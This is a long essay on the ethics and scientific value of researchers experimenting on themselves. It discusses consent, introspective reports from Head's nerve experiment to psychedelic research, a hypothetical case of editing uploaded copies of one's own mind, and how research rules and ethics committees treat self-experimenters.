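*No Right to Trifle with Human Life*, an 1886 notice in the *Medical Record*, rejected self-experimentation in principle, holding that human life is "too precious to be thrown away in mere experimentation." If so, consent cannot settle whether an experiment is acceptable, because the value of a life does not depend on what its owner is willing to do with it. The notice gives no argument for this, though readers who think adults may risk their lives climbing mountains or sailing will want one. Its objection is also narrower than its title suggests, since it condemns a man who takes a new drug to observe its toxic effect "without having previously ascertained its strength," and who could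 have used animals instead. Someone who has done the animal work and raises the dose slowly for the sake of an important result is arguably not trifling with life. On this reading, the notice objects to needless risk, and many self-experimenters could agree with it.

### Whether the investigator gives the best consent

Rosalyn Yalow, who shared the Nobel Prize in medicine in 1977, said that the people in her laboratory always used themselves as subjects because they were "the only ones who can give truly informed consent." She was relying on the common view that consent makes a risk permissible because the subject has understood and accepted it. On this view, consent is better when the subject understands more, and nobody understands an experiment as well as the people who designed it, so their consent should be good enough if anyone's is.

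Yalow's remark is more plausible as a comparison, meaning that researchers can give better-informed consent than lay people. Taken literally, "only" would imply that almost every clinical trial lacks informed consent. That would be disastrous for medicine, because doctors can learn most of what they need to know about sick people only by studying them. *Self-censorship* points out that Barry Marshall had a better idea of what *H. pylori* would do to him than most of his profession, who doubted that it had any effect.

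But Pettenkofer was an expert too. An investigator may know everything that is known about a procedure and still misjudge it because he wants his theory to be true or wants to be famous. Pugh and his co-authors consider the worry that the promise of scientific glory could make researchers stop paying attention to the risks. They are skeptical that this undermines consent, because people often make well-considered decisions when they have a great deal to gain. They are more concerned about amateurs, who can now buy biological materials and instructions without the training to judge either. The defense therefore covers researchers because of what they know about the particular experiment, and a degree is weak evidence of that knowledge.

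Golding thought the informed consent requirement did not apply to him, because it exists to make an investigator tell a subject what he knows, and there was no one to tell. He did have a psychiatrist assess him before he started, who found him competent to weigh the risks. His argument seems right as far as disclosure goes. *Self-censorship* mentions that a consent procedure is also meant to prevent a researcher from improperly controlling a subject's decision and to support trust between them. Neither purpose matters much when the researcher and the subject are the same person.

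Consent has to be voluntary as well as informed, and expertise guarantees only that it is informed. This becomes a problem when researchers experiment on themselves as a team. Yalow said "we," and the members of a laboratory differ widely in rank. A graduate student may understand an injection as well as the professor does but be much less free to decline it.

### Why researchers might go first

The philosopher Hans Jonas made a different case in 1969, in his essay "Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects." Society uses people for its purposes all the time, he observed, and that alone is not what troubles us about experiments. An experimental subject risks becoming a mere thing, a sample on which others act. A signature does not fully repair this. What does, in Jonas's view, is that the subject makes the purpose of the research his own. The argument can be set out as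 follows:

1. It is more acceptable to use someone as a subject the more he identifies with the aim, understands it and is free to refuse.
2. Researchers identify with the aim most and understand it best, and nobody has to recruit a researcher who recruits himself.
3. So the call for volunteers should go to researchers first, and only then, in descending order, to people who share the aim less, understand it less or are less free.

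Prisoners, the poor and others in no position to refuse should be among the last recruited. Sick people should take part, if at all, only in research on their own disease. This reverses the usual practice of the time, when investigators recruited whoever was easiest to get.

Jonas recognized that there are too few researchers, and they are too much alike, to supply modern medicine with subjects. Many are also the wrong age or sex for a given study, or do not have the disease. He answered that investigators should start at the top of the order and need a good reason to depart from it, but they do not have to stop when they run out of colleagues. The order doesn't make a junior colleague the first choice, either. She may share the aim and understand it, but if her career depends on the person asking, she lacks the freedom that was supposed to make researchers good candidates.

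Lawrence Altman, the physician and *New York Times* columnist who wrote *Who Goes First?*, a history of self-experimentation, put the idea more simply. According to the Harvard Gazette, he asked the Harvard panel why an investigator should not volunteer where possible, since nobody can measure an experiment's risk in advance. The investigator's willingness would follow the golden rule and reassure the other volunteers. He opposed a law requiring self-experimentation because it would sometimes force researchers to take unsuitable risks, and he opposed a ban because it could prevent valuable discoveries.

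Susan Reverby, a historian of the Tuskegee syphilis study, answered that this might be a "pyrite rule," after the mineral known as fool's gold. A researcher who does to others what she would do to herself assumes that they are like her, but they may have different concerns, understand the risk less well or be less willing to take it. This is a strong objection to using one's own willingness as a reason why others should accept a risk. It is a weaker objection to Jonas, who wanted researchers to volunteer first because they differ from everyone else.

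Equal treatment can also fail when the researcher has less to gain than the other subjects. Ronald Desrosiers, who was developing an AIDS vaccine, said he had not tried it on himself because he was not at risk of AIDS and so could not benefit. Altman answered that the first trials of a drug usually test safety in healthy people, who don't benefit either.

Robert Banzett, a respiratory physiologist on the Harvard panel who had experimented on his own breathing with a committee's approval, thought that self-experimentation also teaches researchers what it is like to be a subject. Elizabeth Hohmann, who directed research review at a Boston hospital group, suggested that they enroll in somebody else's study. They would learn the same thing there, but Altman's volunteers want to know whether the investigator running their own study would accept its risk, and enrolling elsewhere would not show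 them that.

### What going first does not show

Davis made the most direct case against treating the investigator's participation as an ethical test. In *Self-Experimentation* (2003), Davis argued that an investigator's participation is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that lay people may ethically take part in a study.

Davis argued that self-experimentation is unnecessary because there are better ways to find out whether a study is acceptable. An ethics committee can examine the design and the evidence of risk, and volunteers can hear about the risks and decide for themselves. If the committee approves and volunteers consent, the study does not become unacceptable because the investigator has the wrong blood type or is afraid of needles. Self-experimentation is insufficient because the investigator may be unusually willing to take risks or may be medically untypical. Pettenkofer,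 who was possibly immune to cholera, may have been both. Davis also thought that self-experimentation usually fails as science, because it lacks controls and enough subjects, and that it exposes junior members of a team to undue influence. Davis concluded that nobody should encourage it, "except in certain cases of unusual risk."

That exception is surprising given that Annas singled out life-threatening research as the case where a researcher's participation "adds nothing to the ethical analysis." But the two agree on the main point, that a study too dangerous for a volunteer is still too dangerous when the investigator also takes part.

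Davis's argument refutes the claim that a researcher who has taken a drug may for that reason give it to others. A committee still has good reason to ask more questions of an investigator who knows the risks well but refuses to run them, unless she has a special reason such as the one Desrosiers gave. Neither her refusal nor her agreement would prove whether the study was ethical. Davis's argument also doesn't apply to a researcher who never means to enroll anyone else. Golding did not have to show that other people could safely follow his diet, and he had chosen himself because he thought it unethical to ask them.

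### Whether exposure makes people careful

Altman also thought that a researcher who takes part has to think harder about whether the experiment is dangerous. An investigator who is going to swallow the drug has a selfish reason to check the dose, in addition to any moral reasons. Experiments in which she goes first should therefore be less reckless than those in which only strangers take part. Unlike an appeal to liberty or consent, this is a prediction about behavior, and it could turn out to be false.

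There are reasons to doubt that fear keeps self-experimenters careful. They are not a random sample of researchers, and those least restrained by fear are probably the most likely to volunteer. Reverby spoke of bravado in science and mentioned a wall that the US Public Health Service had devoted to researchers who were, in her phrase, "killed in action." An institution that honors such deaths may be weakening its researchers' fear. *Citizen Health Science*, a survey of research by members of the public, cites work by Dyck and Stewart which found that past self-experimenters had been unable to set clear limits on how far to go. A self-experimenter may also have to decide whether to stop when she is already ill, tired or committed to a result, and when the experiment may be affecting her judgment.

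Golding seems to have seen this problem, and he did not leave the decision entirely to his own sense of danger. The psychiatrist received every weekly pathology report, and the two men agreed at the outset that he would take control only if Golding's life was in immediate danger. This was a high threshold, and Golding went on to lose a good deal of weight and become severely anemic.

These doubts still allow for a smaller effect. Even a reckless man may be more careful with his own heart than with a stranger's, so sharing the risk may help without being enough. The famous cases can't show how large the effect is, because histories of self-experimentation cover the researchers who went first and omit the larger number who did not. Any effect also depends on the researcher taking the same risk as the other subjects, and taking it before they do. Reed was never bitten, so the risk of a mosquito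 bite could not have improved his judgment much.

Each of the four defenses depends on a different fact about the person who chooses the experiment. Mill's principle protects her because she bears the harm. Yalow's argument depends on her understanding what will happen, and Jonas's on her sharing the aim. The argument about recklessness applies only if she is exposed to the danger. This is not quite the same as bearing the harm, since a danger can restrain her only if she expects it to reach her while she can still change the plan. All four facts were true of Golding. In the case of the student and her adviser, the adviser chooses the experiment, understands what will happen and cares about the result, but the student is infected with hookworm.

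## Whether the researcher's own report is a scientific reason to be the subject

Yalow thought that researchers give the best-informed consent. Other scientists have thought that researchers also give the best descriptions. A blood test can show whether a diet of rice has made someone anemic, but no instrument can show what it is like to breathe an unfamiliar gas or to lose the feeling in a hand. Somebody has to undergo the change and describe it. The case for choosing the researcher runs:

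1. Some research asks what a change in the mind or the senses is like.
2. Only someone who undergoes the change can report this at first hand.
3. A report precise enough for science takes knowledge and practice, which researchers have and most people lack.
4. So in such research, the researcher should be the subject.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because the first three steps support using a trained subject, who need not be the person who designed the experiment. To justify using the researcher in particular, a defender has to add that nobody else has the training, or that the researcher cannot understand other people's reports without having had the experience herself.

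### Davy's gas and Brown-Séquard's extract

In 1799 the chemist Humphry Davy, then twenty, began breathing nitrous oxide at an institution in Bristol that was testing gases as medicines. The gas made him giddy and then delighted, and when he had an inflamed gum, he noticed that the pain faded after a few breaths. An animal, like Haldane's rabbit, could not have told anyone how the gas felt. In his 1800 book, Davy suggested that surgeons might use the gas in operations, but dentists took up the idea only in the 1840s.

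After breathing nitrous oxide in a closed box for more than an hour, and then more from a bag, Davy told a colleague that "nothing exists but thoughts." His remark is good evidence of how convinced he felt, but not of what exists. Davy also collected reports from his friends, including the poets Coleridge and Southey. One of the Wedgwoods, the pottery family, doubted that the gas did anything. Davy first gave him ordinary air without telling him, and he felt nothing. When Wedgwood then breathed the real gas, he felt its effects. This was an early use of blinding, which means keeping a subject from knowing which treatment he is getting, and Davy could not have done it to himself.

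In 1889, the 72-year-old physiologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard, who advised physicians to try remedies on themselves, injected himself with extracts of dog and guinea pig testicles and reported that he had regained much of his former strength. He also measured his forearm strength with a dynamometer. More than a century later, Australian researchers prepared the extract by his method and found far too little testosterone in it to have any effect. He most likely felt stronger because he hoped to, and believing he was stronger may well have made him pull harder on the dynamometer.

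### The nerve in Henry Head's arm

The London neurologist Henry Head had practical reasons for experimenting on himself. Since 1901 he had been testing hospital patients who had lost feeling after nerve injuries. Many stopped coming, and he thought few of them could describe their sensations well, which he attributed partly to their being working-class, a common prejudice at the time. Testing also tired the patients. According to *Studies in Neurology* (Head, Rivers and colleagues, 1920), if the examiner first works out the faintest touch a patient can feel on his healthy hand, the patient's attention is exhausted before they reach the injured one. With Head's own arm, the examiners could repeat a failed session on another day without relying on a patient's goodwill.

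In April 1903 a surgeon cut the radial nerve in Head's left arm, removed a sliver and stitched the ends together so that the nerve would grow back. For more than four years the psychologist W. H. R. Rivers tested the hand, usually every week. Head closed his eyes and let his thoughts drift, trying to forget the experiment. Rivers touched him with cotton wool, needles, the points of a compass and test tubes of hot or iced water, and wrote down what Head said.

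This arrangement was much better than Brown-Séquard's. Head knew which nerve the surgeon had cut, but not what Rivers would do next. Rivers could check Head's report of feeling two compass points because he knew whether there had been two, but he had no way to check Head's description of a sensation as "burning" rather than "stinging."

Right after the operation, Head could still feel someone pressing on the hand, but he could not feel cotton wool, a pinprick, heat or cold on the affected skin. According to Head and Rivers, sensation then came back in two stages. First he could feel pricks and extremes of temperature, but the feeling was crude, spread widely and was often more unpleasant than normal. They called this *protopathic* sensibility. Much later he could feel light touch, tell warm from cool and distinguish two nearby points, which they called *epicritic* sensibility. They concluded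 that the skin has two separate systems of nerves, which regrow at different speeds.

Patients with no theory to defend seemed to recover in the same order. One was a plumber whose nerves surgeons rejoined in June 1902 after he put his hand through a glass panel. By September 1903 he could feel pricks and extreme temperatures almost everywhere on the hand, but the area where he could not feel cotton wool was as large as before the operation, and it had begun to shrink by December. His case is useful support for the theory, although the people testing him were also developing it. According to *Sir Henry Head*, an entry in a bibliography of medical history, the theory dominated neurological thought until 1940.

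Other researchers cut their own nerves and disagreed with Head. In 1909 the London surgeons Wilfred Trotter and Morriston Davies reported the results of cutting several of their own nerves. Like Head, they noticed that recovering skin could feel unpleasantly sensitive, but they did not find two separate stages. Edwin Boring, an American psychologist, cut a nerve in his forearm and reported in 1916 that he had not found them either. Head replied to his critics in an appendix to *Studies in Neurology*, but neurologists eventually abandoned the two systems as he had described them. The experimenters agreed fairly well on some of what they felt but much less on how to classify it. Head's expertise may have helped him describe the sensations, but it may also have encouraged him to sort them into the two groups he had in mind.

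### One subject who knows the hypothesis

An experiment sometimes needs only one subject. Doctors run *n-of-1 trials*, in which one patient alternates between a drug and a placebo in random order while a pharmacist keeps the record of which is which. A researcher could test a drug on herself this way, so self-experiments can be blinded. But the method works only if the effect wears off between rounds and the subject cannot tell the drug from the placebo. Cutting a nerve meets neither condition, and the same is true of almost anything that changes the mind strikingly. Even a perfect n-of-1 trial shows only what happens to that one person.

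Psychologists around 1900 hoped that training would make up for some of these weaknesses. Edward Titchener, at Cornell University, taught his subjects, whom he called observers, to describe sensations rather than the objects that caused them. An observer looking at a white page in shadow was supposed to report the gray patch he saw, not the white page he knew was there. Members of the laboratory often served as each other's observers. Titchener had studied in Leipzig with Wilhelm Wundt, who, according to Boring's later history of introspection, would not publish data from an observer who had performed fewer than 10,000 practice reactions.

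This training did not prevent a dispute over whether people can think without images. In Würzburg in 1901, Karl Marbe asked observers to lift two weights and describe how they judged which was heavier. The judgment came to them without any image or sensation that they could find to explain it. Other experiments in Würzburg produced similar reports of *imageless thought*. Titchener held that thought consists of sensations, images and feelings, and his own observers at Cornell reported faint images or slight muscular sensations in such cases. Each side could reply that the other's observers had missed something or had mistaken one thing for another. Rivers could check Head's answers against his compass, but neither side had a comparable way to check its observers' reports.

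The trained observers also agreed with the head of their laboratory suspiciously often. A beginner who starts to report faint images may be getting better at introspection or learning what his professor expects to hear, and more practice of the same kind would not settle which.

### Schwitzgebel's doubts and Hurlburt's beeper

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) that people are often wrong about their own current experience, even when they pay attention and have no reason to lie. Many people believe they see a wide area clearly all at once, but if they look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, they usually cannot identify it until it is close to the center of their vision. Schwitzgebel has also compared surveys of dreams. In 1942, about 70 percent of the American students questioned said they rarely or never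 saw colors in dreams, while in 2001 fewer than 20 percent of a similar group said so. Dreams may have changed, but he thinks people more likely described them by analogy with the films of their day.

The card example is the less damaging of the two, because it shows that a person can correct a mistaken belief about experience by testing it. No comparable test exists for last night's dream, or for whether a thought came with a faint image. Schwitzgebel has also cautiously defended Titchener's training. Such training is easiest to trust where somebody can check the answer. For example, when two notes sound together, people can often learn to hear a third, quieter tone whose pitch the experimenter can calculate in advance.

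The psychologist Russell Hurlburt agrees that people are poor at generalizing about their minds, but thinks they can describe single moments well if an interviewer helps them. In his method, *Descriptive Experience Sampling*, a participant carries a beeper that sounds at random, usually a few times a day. She notes what was in her experience just before each beep, and an interviewer questions her about those moments within about 24 hours. The interviewer tries not to suggest answers, and the participant gets better at the task over several days. Some people who were sure they think in words discover that hardly any of their samples contain words.

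Some participants also report thoughts without words or images, much as the Würzburg observers did. Hurlburt has argued that the two old laboratories recorded similar experiences and differed mainly in how they interpreted them. If so, introspection was more reliable in that dispute than its reputation suggests. Schwitzgebel sat in on one participant's interviews, and in *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), which he and Hurlburt wrote about her, he still doubted many details of her reports.

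Even if Hurlburt is right, his method offers little support to a researcher who wants to be her own subject. His participants do not need a theory of the mind, and he works hard to keep his own theory from influencing their answers. The interviewer supplies most of the expertise. The best modern defense of introspective reports therefore supports using two people, with the one who knows the hypothesis asking the questions.

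### Whether psychedelic researchers should take the drugs

Researchers are now having a similar argument about psychedelics, drugs such as LSD and psilocybin that can profoundly alter perception and thought. The field arguably began with self-experiment. The chemist Albert Hofmann discovered LSD's mental effects when he accidentally absorbed some, five years after he first made it, and a few days later he took it deliberately.

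In 1957, when psychiatrists were using psychedelics to imitate psychosis, the psychiatrist Humphry Osmond wrote that anyone doing so "should start with oneself," since otherwise they could not make sense of what other people told them. Hendricks and Nichols (2023) quote this passage in *The Elephant in the Room* and find similar views among his contemporaries. However, Elizabeth Nielson and Jeffrey Guss, who have written about therapists' own use of psychedelics, note substantial concern that first-hand experience had damaged researchers' objectivity.

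Jussi Jylkkä and Aila Mustamo (2025) surveyed 111 academic psychedelic researchers for *Psychedelic researchers' own experiences of psychedelic substances*. Eighty-five percent had taken a classic psychedelic, compared with about 14 percent of Americans. The true figure for researchers may be lower, because some recruitment notices mentioned personal experience and people who had used psychedelics may have been more willing to answer. An earlier survey of therapists in a psilocybin trial found that almost 90 percent had used psychedelics, but Blossom's *Personal Psychedelic Use Is Common Among a Sample of Psychedelic Therapists* points out that few of those invited replied.

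The researchers in Jylkkä and Mustamo's survey valued their experiences and were also wary of them:

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| My own experiences have helped me do my research | 67% | 25% |
| My own experiences have helped me understand my participants' experiences (75 respondents) | 91% | 3% |
| Personal experience is crucial for researchers in psychology and psychiatry | 61% | 30% |
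| Personal experience is crucial for researchers in medicine and neuroscience | 49% | 38% |
| There is a substantial risk that researchers' own experiences bias their results | 82% | 12% |

At least 43 percent must have agreed both that experience is crucial in psychology and psychiatry and that it risks biasing results, since 61 and 82 percent add up to 143. These views are consistent, because a source of information can be both indispensable and unreliable. But the 91 percent figure shows only that researchers feel they understand their participants better. To test whether they do, someone would have to compare their interpretations with those of colleagues who had never taken the drugs.

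Respondents who had used classic psychedelics more often were more likely to agree that the drugs could improve healthy people's well-being, change society for the better, help solve the ecological crisis and answer spiritual questions. They were not significantly more likely to agree that the drugs have exceptional potential in psychiatric treatment, where clinical trials supply more of the evidence. However, 85 percent of the sample agreed with this, which left little room for a difference. Jylkkä and Mustamo do not claim that the drugs caused these opinions, and enthusiasts may simply take more psychedelics.

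Manoj Doss, a neuroscientist who studies psychedelics, said in an interview that he knew only one psychedelic researcher who had never taken the drugs. The interview is quoted in *Psychedelics*, a review of their safety and efficacy. He called researchers' own drug use a conflict of interest, arguing that those who liked a drug will be tempted to say mostly positive things about it. This worry is reasonable, though it applies to anyone who has built a career on a treatment. Jylkkä and Mustamo add that inexperience can also bias a researcher, who may overlook something in the experience that matters to participants.

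Hendricks and Nichols doubt that personal experience makes anyone a better therapist. They found no evidence that addiction counselors are more effective if they have been addicted themselves, and nobody expects an oncologist to have survived cancer. That comparison is weaker for research into what a drug feels like, since an oncologist can treat a tumor without knowing how it feels. Experience can even mislead. Al Hubbard, an early promoter of LSD and a devout Catholic, gave the drug to a Jewish business executive and kept waving pictures of Jesus at him, and the results were disastrous. Hendricks and Nichols want randomized trials to test whether personal use helps clinicians, which would be more informative than another survey of people who chose to take the drugs.

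Admitting to personal use also lowers the public's view of a researcher's integrity, according to research that Warren (2021) described in *Drug researchers who admit to using psychedelics*. In Times Higher Education's *Is it still too dangerous for researchers to admit drug use?*, Matthias Forstmann, one of the psychologists behind that research, said that it may seem hypocritical for scientists to recommend psychedelics to others while ruling out ever taking them. In Jylkkä and Mustamo's sample, 41 percent felt able to be open in public about whether they had taken the drugs, and only 25 percent felt able to be open with their study participants. Readers who don't know that a researcher took the drug can't allow for a possible bias.

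### What Mara could learn from her copies

Mara wants to know whether her edit enlarges the copy's working memory, and what it is like to have a larger one. She can answer the first question without an introspective report, by reading out lists of digits and counting how many the copy repeats correctly. Only the second question gives her a scientific reason to want an expert subject.

For either question, Mara would have a better control than any earlier self-experimenter. Head compared his left hand with his right, and Golding compared his blood before and after his diet. Patients in n-of-1 trials remember the last round, and the last dose may still be affecting them. Mara could start ten copies from one backup in identical virtual rooms, choose five at random and edit only those. No copy would have practiced the tests or be recovering from an earlier treatment. She should pause and restart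 the other five just as she does the edited copies, but write their brain states back unchanged, so that any effect of the procedure itself shows up in both groups.

If the software is perfectly repeatable, Mara needs only one unedited copy for comparison. Otherwise, small accidents will make even unedited copies differ, and she will need several to see how much they vary without an edit. If the edited copies differ from the unedited ones by much more than that, the edit is almost certainly the cause. With more copies, she could measure more precisely what the edit does to a mind like hers, though not to other people's, but she would also expose more minds to any harm it causes.

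Mara could also keep the copies blind, a protection Brown-Séquard lacked, by waiting until after the scan to choose at random which ones to edit. Each copy would wake remembering the plan and knowing that it had an even chance of being edited, but it would not know the result. A colleague who also didn't know the result could give each copy a virtual beeper and interview it by Hurlburt's method.

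The blinding would fail if the edit worked well enough for the copies to notice. Participants in psychedelic trials can usually tell whether they received the drug, and a copy that suddenly finds it can hold fifteen digits in mind will conclude that it was edited. Mara also could not keep any copy blind to the hypothesis, since each would remember thinking of it and would share her hope that it is true. As long as the copies cannot tell which group they are in, this hope should affect both groups about equally. Once they can tell, only the edited copies have a reason to find their new minds impressive.

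The edit might also change the ability to report. Describing an experience takes working memory, because the speaker has to hold the experience in mind while searching for words. If the edited copies describe their thoughts as richer and more detailed, their thoughts may really be richer, or the copies may just be better at describing the same thoughts. Comparing them with unedited copies can show that the edit changed the reports, but not which explanation is right. The reports would be even harder to interpret if the edit made a copy more confident or less inclined to doubt its own judgment. Davy's intoxication wore off, so he could reconsider when sober what he had said under the gas. Mara could try something similar by reversing the edit in a running copy and asking it to look back, though it would have to rely on memories it formed while edited.

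Mara hears the copy's report second-hand. Osmond wanted investigators to take the drug so that they would understand their subjects, and Mara, whose own brain is unedited, would be like an investigator who had not taken it. She would still have an advantage over an ordinary interviewer because the copy learned its words from the same life. When it compares a feeling to the first week after her father's funeral, she knows what it means. This helps only if the edit has not changed how the copy remembers or compares such things. Editing a copy will not give Mara first-hand knowledge, even if she needs it to interpret the results, and if she does not need it, she has lost one of the main reasons for using herself.

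For a careful test of the edit, a trained volunteer would probably be a better subject than Mara. She could teach him to describe his experience by practicing on things she can check, as Rivers did with the compass, and then scan him without telling him what she expects the edit to do. Unlike Mara's copies, his would not know the hypothesis. She would lose the shared memories and perhaps some technical knowledge. That knowledge might matter if nobody yet knows what to ask about, because an expert may notice an odd effect that a volunteer would not think to mention. Even then, she could bring in a colleague who knows the field but not the hypothesis. With a volunteer, though, the copies would bear the risk of somebody else's experiment, and Mara could not defend it by saying that she was experimenting on herself.

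## How the rules treat investigators who are their own subjects

If Mara scanned a volunteer and edited his copies, an ethics committee would have to approve the study first. She might hope to avoid this by using her own scan. The writers of research rules have mostly assumed that the investigator and the subject are different people, and few of the rules mention cases where they are the same. The best-known exception is a clause from 1947, which readers often take to mean more than it does.

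### Article 5 of the Nuremberg Code

After trying German doctors for their experiments on prisoners, American judges at Nuremberg set out ten principles for research on people, now known as the Nuremberg Code. Article 5 forbids experiments where there is "an a priori reason to believe that death or disabling injury will ..." The judges added an exception: "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects."

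The clause suggests that a ban might not apply, and the word "perhaps" leaves even that uncertain. It does not require researchers to go first in dangerous experiments, although some summaries say it does. It fits an experiment in which doctors share a danger with other subjects at least as well as one in which a doctor takes the danger alone.

George Annas's account of the drafting, in *Self experimentation and the Nuremberg Code*, suggests that the drafters had the shared danger in mind. The prosecutors, and apparently the judges, worried that the defendants would point to American military experiments that had knowingly risked subjects' lives, above all Walter Reed's yellow fever work in Cuba. Two physicians who advised the prosecution each proposed wording that mentioned yellow fever. Leo Alexander wanted to add "such as was done in the case of Walter Reed's yellow fever experiments."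 Andrew Ivy's version covered experiments in which "the experimenters serve as subjects along with non-scientific personnel," so lay people would be in danger too.

The defense raised yellow fever when it cross-examined Ivy. He testified that he could not recall the details, but said that Reed's team, unlike the Nazi doctors, had not acted under government or military orders. This claim was odd because Reed was an army physician. Annas found nothing in the testimony to suggest that an investigator's willingness to be a subject could justify putting other people at risk of death.

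Annas thinks the judges should have stopped at the word "occur" and condemned Reed's experiments, because they would predictably kill subjects who were not investigators. None of Reed's paid volunteers died, but he could not have counted on that. The drafting history alone does not refute the exception, since someone might defend the clause better than the people who wrote it did. Annas's main objection is that an investigator's participation does nothing to justify the risk to anyone else. This is persuasive about Reed but does not apply when the investigator is the only subject. Annas denies that such an experiment is research at all, so he would abolish the exception for dangerous experiments on groups but leave a lone investigator such as Golding, who starved himself of folate, free of ethics review.

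### What later rules leave out

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research, does not mention self-experimentation, even in its 2024 revision. It makes researchers responsible for protecting participants. This responsibility never passes to the participants, even when they have consented. When a researcher is her own participant, this could mean either that she must protect herself or that another researcher must.

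In *Review of Scientific Self-Experimentation*, Hanley, Bains and Church (2018) traced medical ethics from Hippocrates to Good Clinical Practice, the international standard for clinical trials, and found no ethical barrier to self-experimentation. In their view, when the subject is truly the investigator, there is no other party to protect. Their review predates the current version of the standard, ICH E6(R3), from 2025. They also reported only the absence of a barrier, not an explicit permission, and people disagree about what that absence implies.

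In the United States, the main regulation is the Common Rule, which covers human-subjects research that federal agencies conduct or fund. *Ethical Considerations for Enrolling "Invested Parties" in Large-Scale Clinical Studies* (Owens, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) points out that federal regulations do not specifically address self-experimentation. Whether they cover it depends on how they define research and a human subject. Research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." A human subject is "a living individual about whom an investigator" obtains information by intervening or interacting with that individual, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Neither definition specifies whether the investigator and the individual can be the same person.

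The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and vaccines, does not officially distinguish self-experimentation from any other human trial, according to Endocrine News' *Mad Scientists*. An investigator may join her own study if a committee has approved the study and she qualifies like any other volunteer. This works well for a doctor who enrolls in a hospital trial, but it is less clear how it applies to someone who makes a vaccine at home and takes it.

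Golding took the Declaration's silence on self-experimentation to mean that he didn't need committee approval, because the Declaration concerns research on other people. Oregon State University's *What if I want to enroll in my own research study?* reaches the opposite conclusion because federal regulations don't distinguish investigators who enroll themselves from other subjects: "If you participate in your own research, you are an enrolled subject." One way to choose between these readings is to ask what committee review is for. If its only purpose is to protect subjects from investigators, Golding is right, because he had no other person to protect. But Oregon State gives two further purposes: to protect researchers from unwarranted risks and to let a neutral third party question whether the data will be credible. Both apply to a lone self-experimenter. A defender of liberty will object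 to the first as paternalism. The second is harder to dismiss, because a researcher gains very little by risking her health for data that nobody can trust.

### What ethics committees do in practice

With little guidance, committees have decided for themselves how to handle self-experimentation. Hanley and colleagues surveyed them and found that about a third of those that responded had a policy on it, and about a third did not require self-experimenters to have their proposals reviewed. Whether a committee had a policy was unrelated to whether it required review. These fractions cover only the committees that responded, and those that had already considered the matter may have been more willing to reply.

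They also surveyed members of three leading scientific academies. About half of the respondents had experimented on themselves, and roughly a fifth had done so in a serious way. Self-experimenters may have been more willing to answer, but the practice is evidently familiar to many people whose institutions have no written rule about it. Hanley and his co-authors want institutions to leave self-experimenters alone except in exceptional circumstances.

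*Self-censorship* reports that Allen Weisse, who counted the deaths of self-experimenters, wrote to review boards about their practice and found that some might decline to approve any self-experimentation. The Harvard Gazette also mentioned that some boards categorically exclude investigators from their own experiments, while others decide case by case. A researcher could therefore need no approval at one institution, need ordinary approval at a second and be unable to get approval at a third.

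The University of Houston's written policy *Self-Experimentation*, which is unrelated to Davis's paper of the same title, requires standard review even when the investigator is the only subject. The university worries mainly that an investigator may care more about a novel idea than about her own welfare, so it wants a neutral committee to weigh the risk and add safeguards if necessary. She must also write a consent form for herself with all the usual elements, declaring that she knows the procedures count as research on human subjects and that she is performing them on herself voluntarily. Writing the form makes her set out the risks where the committee can see them, and it would make it difficult for her to claim afterward that she had only been tinkering in private.

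In large studies, an investigator who enrolls is usually one subject among thousands, and the problems are more mundane. Owens and colleagues advised an American study of long COVID with 198 sites. Many sites had enrolled their own investigators and staff, while some local committees had forbidden it. Owens and colleagues describe several cases based loosely on real ones. In one, an investigator is paid to take part and receives a gas card for travel to the hospital, although she already works there. In another, a study coordinator worries about opening her own medical record by accident. Owens and her co-authors recommend letting investigators and staff enroll by default, with safeguards for privacy and for the accuracy of the data.

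Even autobiographical research can involve other people. The University of Manitoba's *Research Involving Self-Study Guidelines* (2025) cover autobiography and similar work in which the researcher is the participant. They quote Canada's national research ethics policy, which notes that self-study may draw on the researcher's interactions with other people or information about them. For example, a researcher who writes about her divorce also writes about her former husband, who has not consented to the study.

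### Golding's ethics statement and Halassy's viruses

Golding belonged to no institution, so no ethics committee had authority over his experiment, which involved eating rice. The rules affected him only when he wanted to publish in the journal SpringerPlus, which required informed consent and a committee's approval. Golding acknowledged that he had neither and gave four reasons why publication was still ethical.

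His first reason was that he did not need consent from himself, and there was no institution to coerce him. His second was that the Declaration was silent and an independent researcher had no ethics committee to consult. His third was that a psychiatrist had monitored his safety, and his fourth was that his motives were good. In 2009 he had noticed that three commercial tests for folate in red blood cells gave very different results, and he worried about pregnant women and other patients whose doctors might rely on the tests.

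His concern was justified. By the end, Golding was severely deficient, yet two of the three laboratories had never reported a red-cell folate below the normal range. This result made the experiment valuable, but neither its value nor his good motive shows that the risk was acceptable. Nor does the lack of a committee of his own show that review was unnecessary. His points about consent and monitoring are stronger, because there he explains how he dealt with problems that a committee would have raised. The journal published the paper, and a similar statement accompanied Golding's later study, *Experimental vitamin B12 deficiency in a human subject*.

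A university student would probably find it harder to follow his example. *Ethical considerations for researchers developing and testing minimal-risk devices* discusses a doctoral student who wants to try a device on himself. Many universities would require him to get approval first, and he would probably need evidence of independent review to publish, even if all the data came from his own body.

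Beata Halassy, a virologist, injected her breast tumor with viruses from her own laboratory. According to *Self-censorship*, her institution's review board stated that the case report did not need ethics review because it was a "case of self-experimentation." But Halassy later said that the report was hard to publish because journals had concerns about the ethics of self-experimentation.

The board had some grounds for leniency. Halassy knew what other treatments were available, and her oncologist had agreed to monitor the tumor and would have switched her back to conventional therapy if it had grown or the viruses had harmed her. She had chosen a measles vaccine strain and another virus that causes flu-like symptoms at worst. But the preparations were research grade, which is less pure than clinical grade, and the report did not explain why she used them. A committee might have asked about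 that before the first injection.

Journals had a different reason to hesitate: other cancer patients might try viruses before standard treatment. Halassy and her co-authors warned readers against this. Any report of a striking recovery in one patient carries the same risk, whoever gave the treatment, so that risk does not justify treating self-experiments more strictly than other case reports.

### Vaccines made at home

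RaDVaC's members developed a nasal COVID-19 vaccine for their own use and tested it on themselves months before approved vaccines were available. They were scientists and citizen scientists from several countries, so no single university could have reviewed what all of them did. Their evidence that the vaccine worked was only anecdotal, according to Science News' *He made beer that's also a vaccine. Now controversy is brewing*, and in 2024 they switched to a formulation that had produced immunity in animals.

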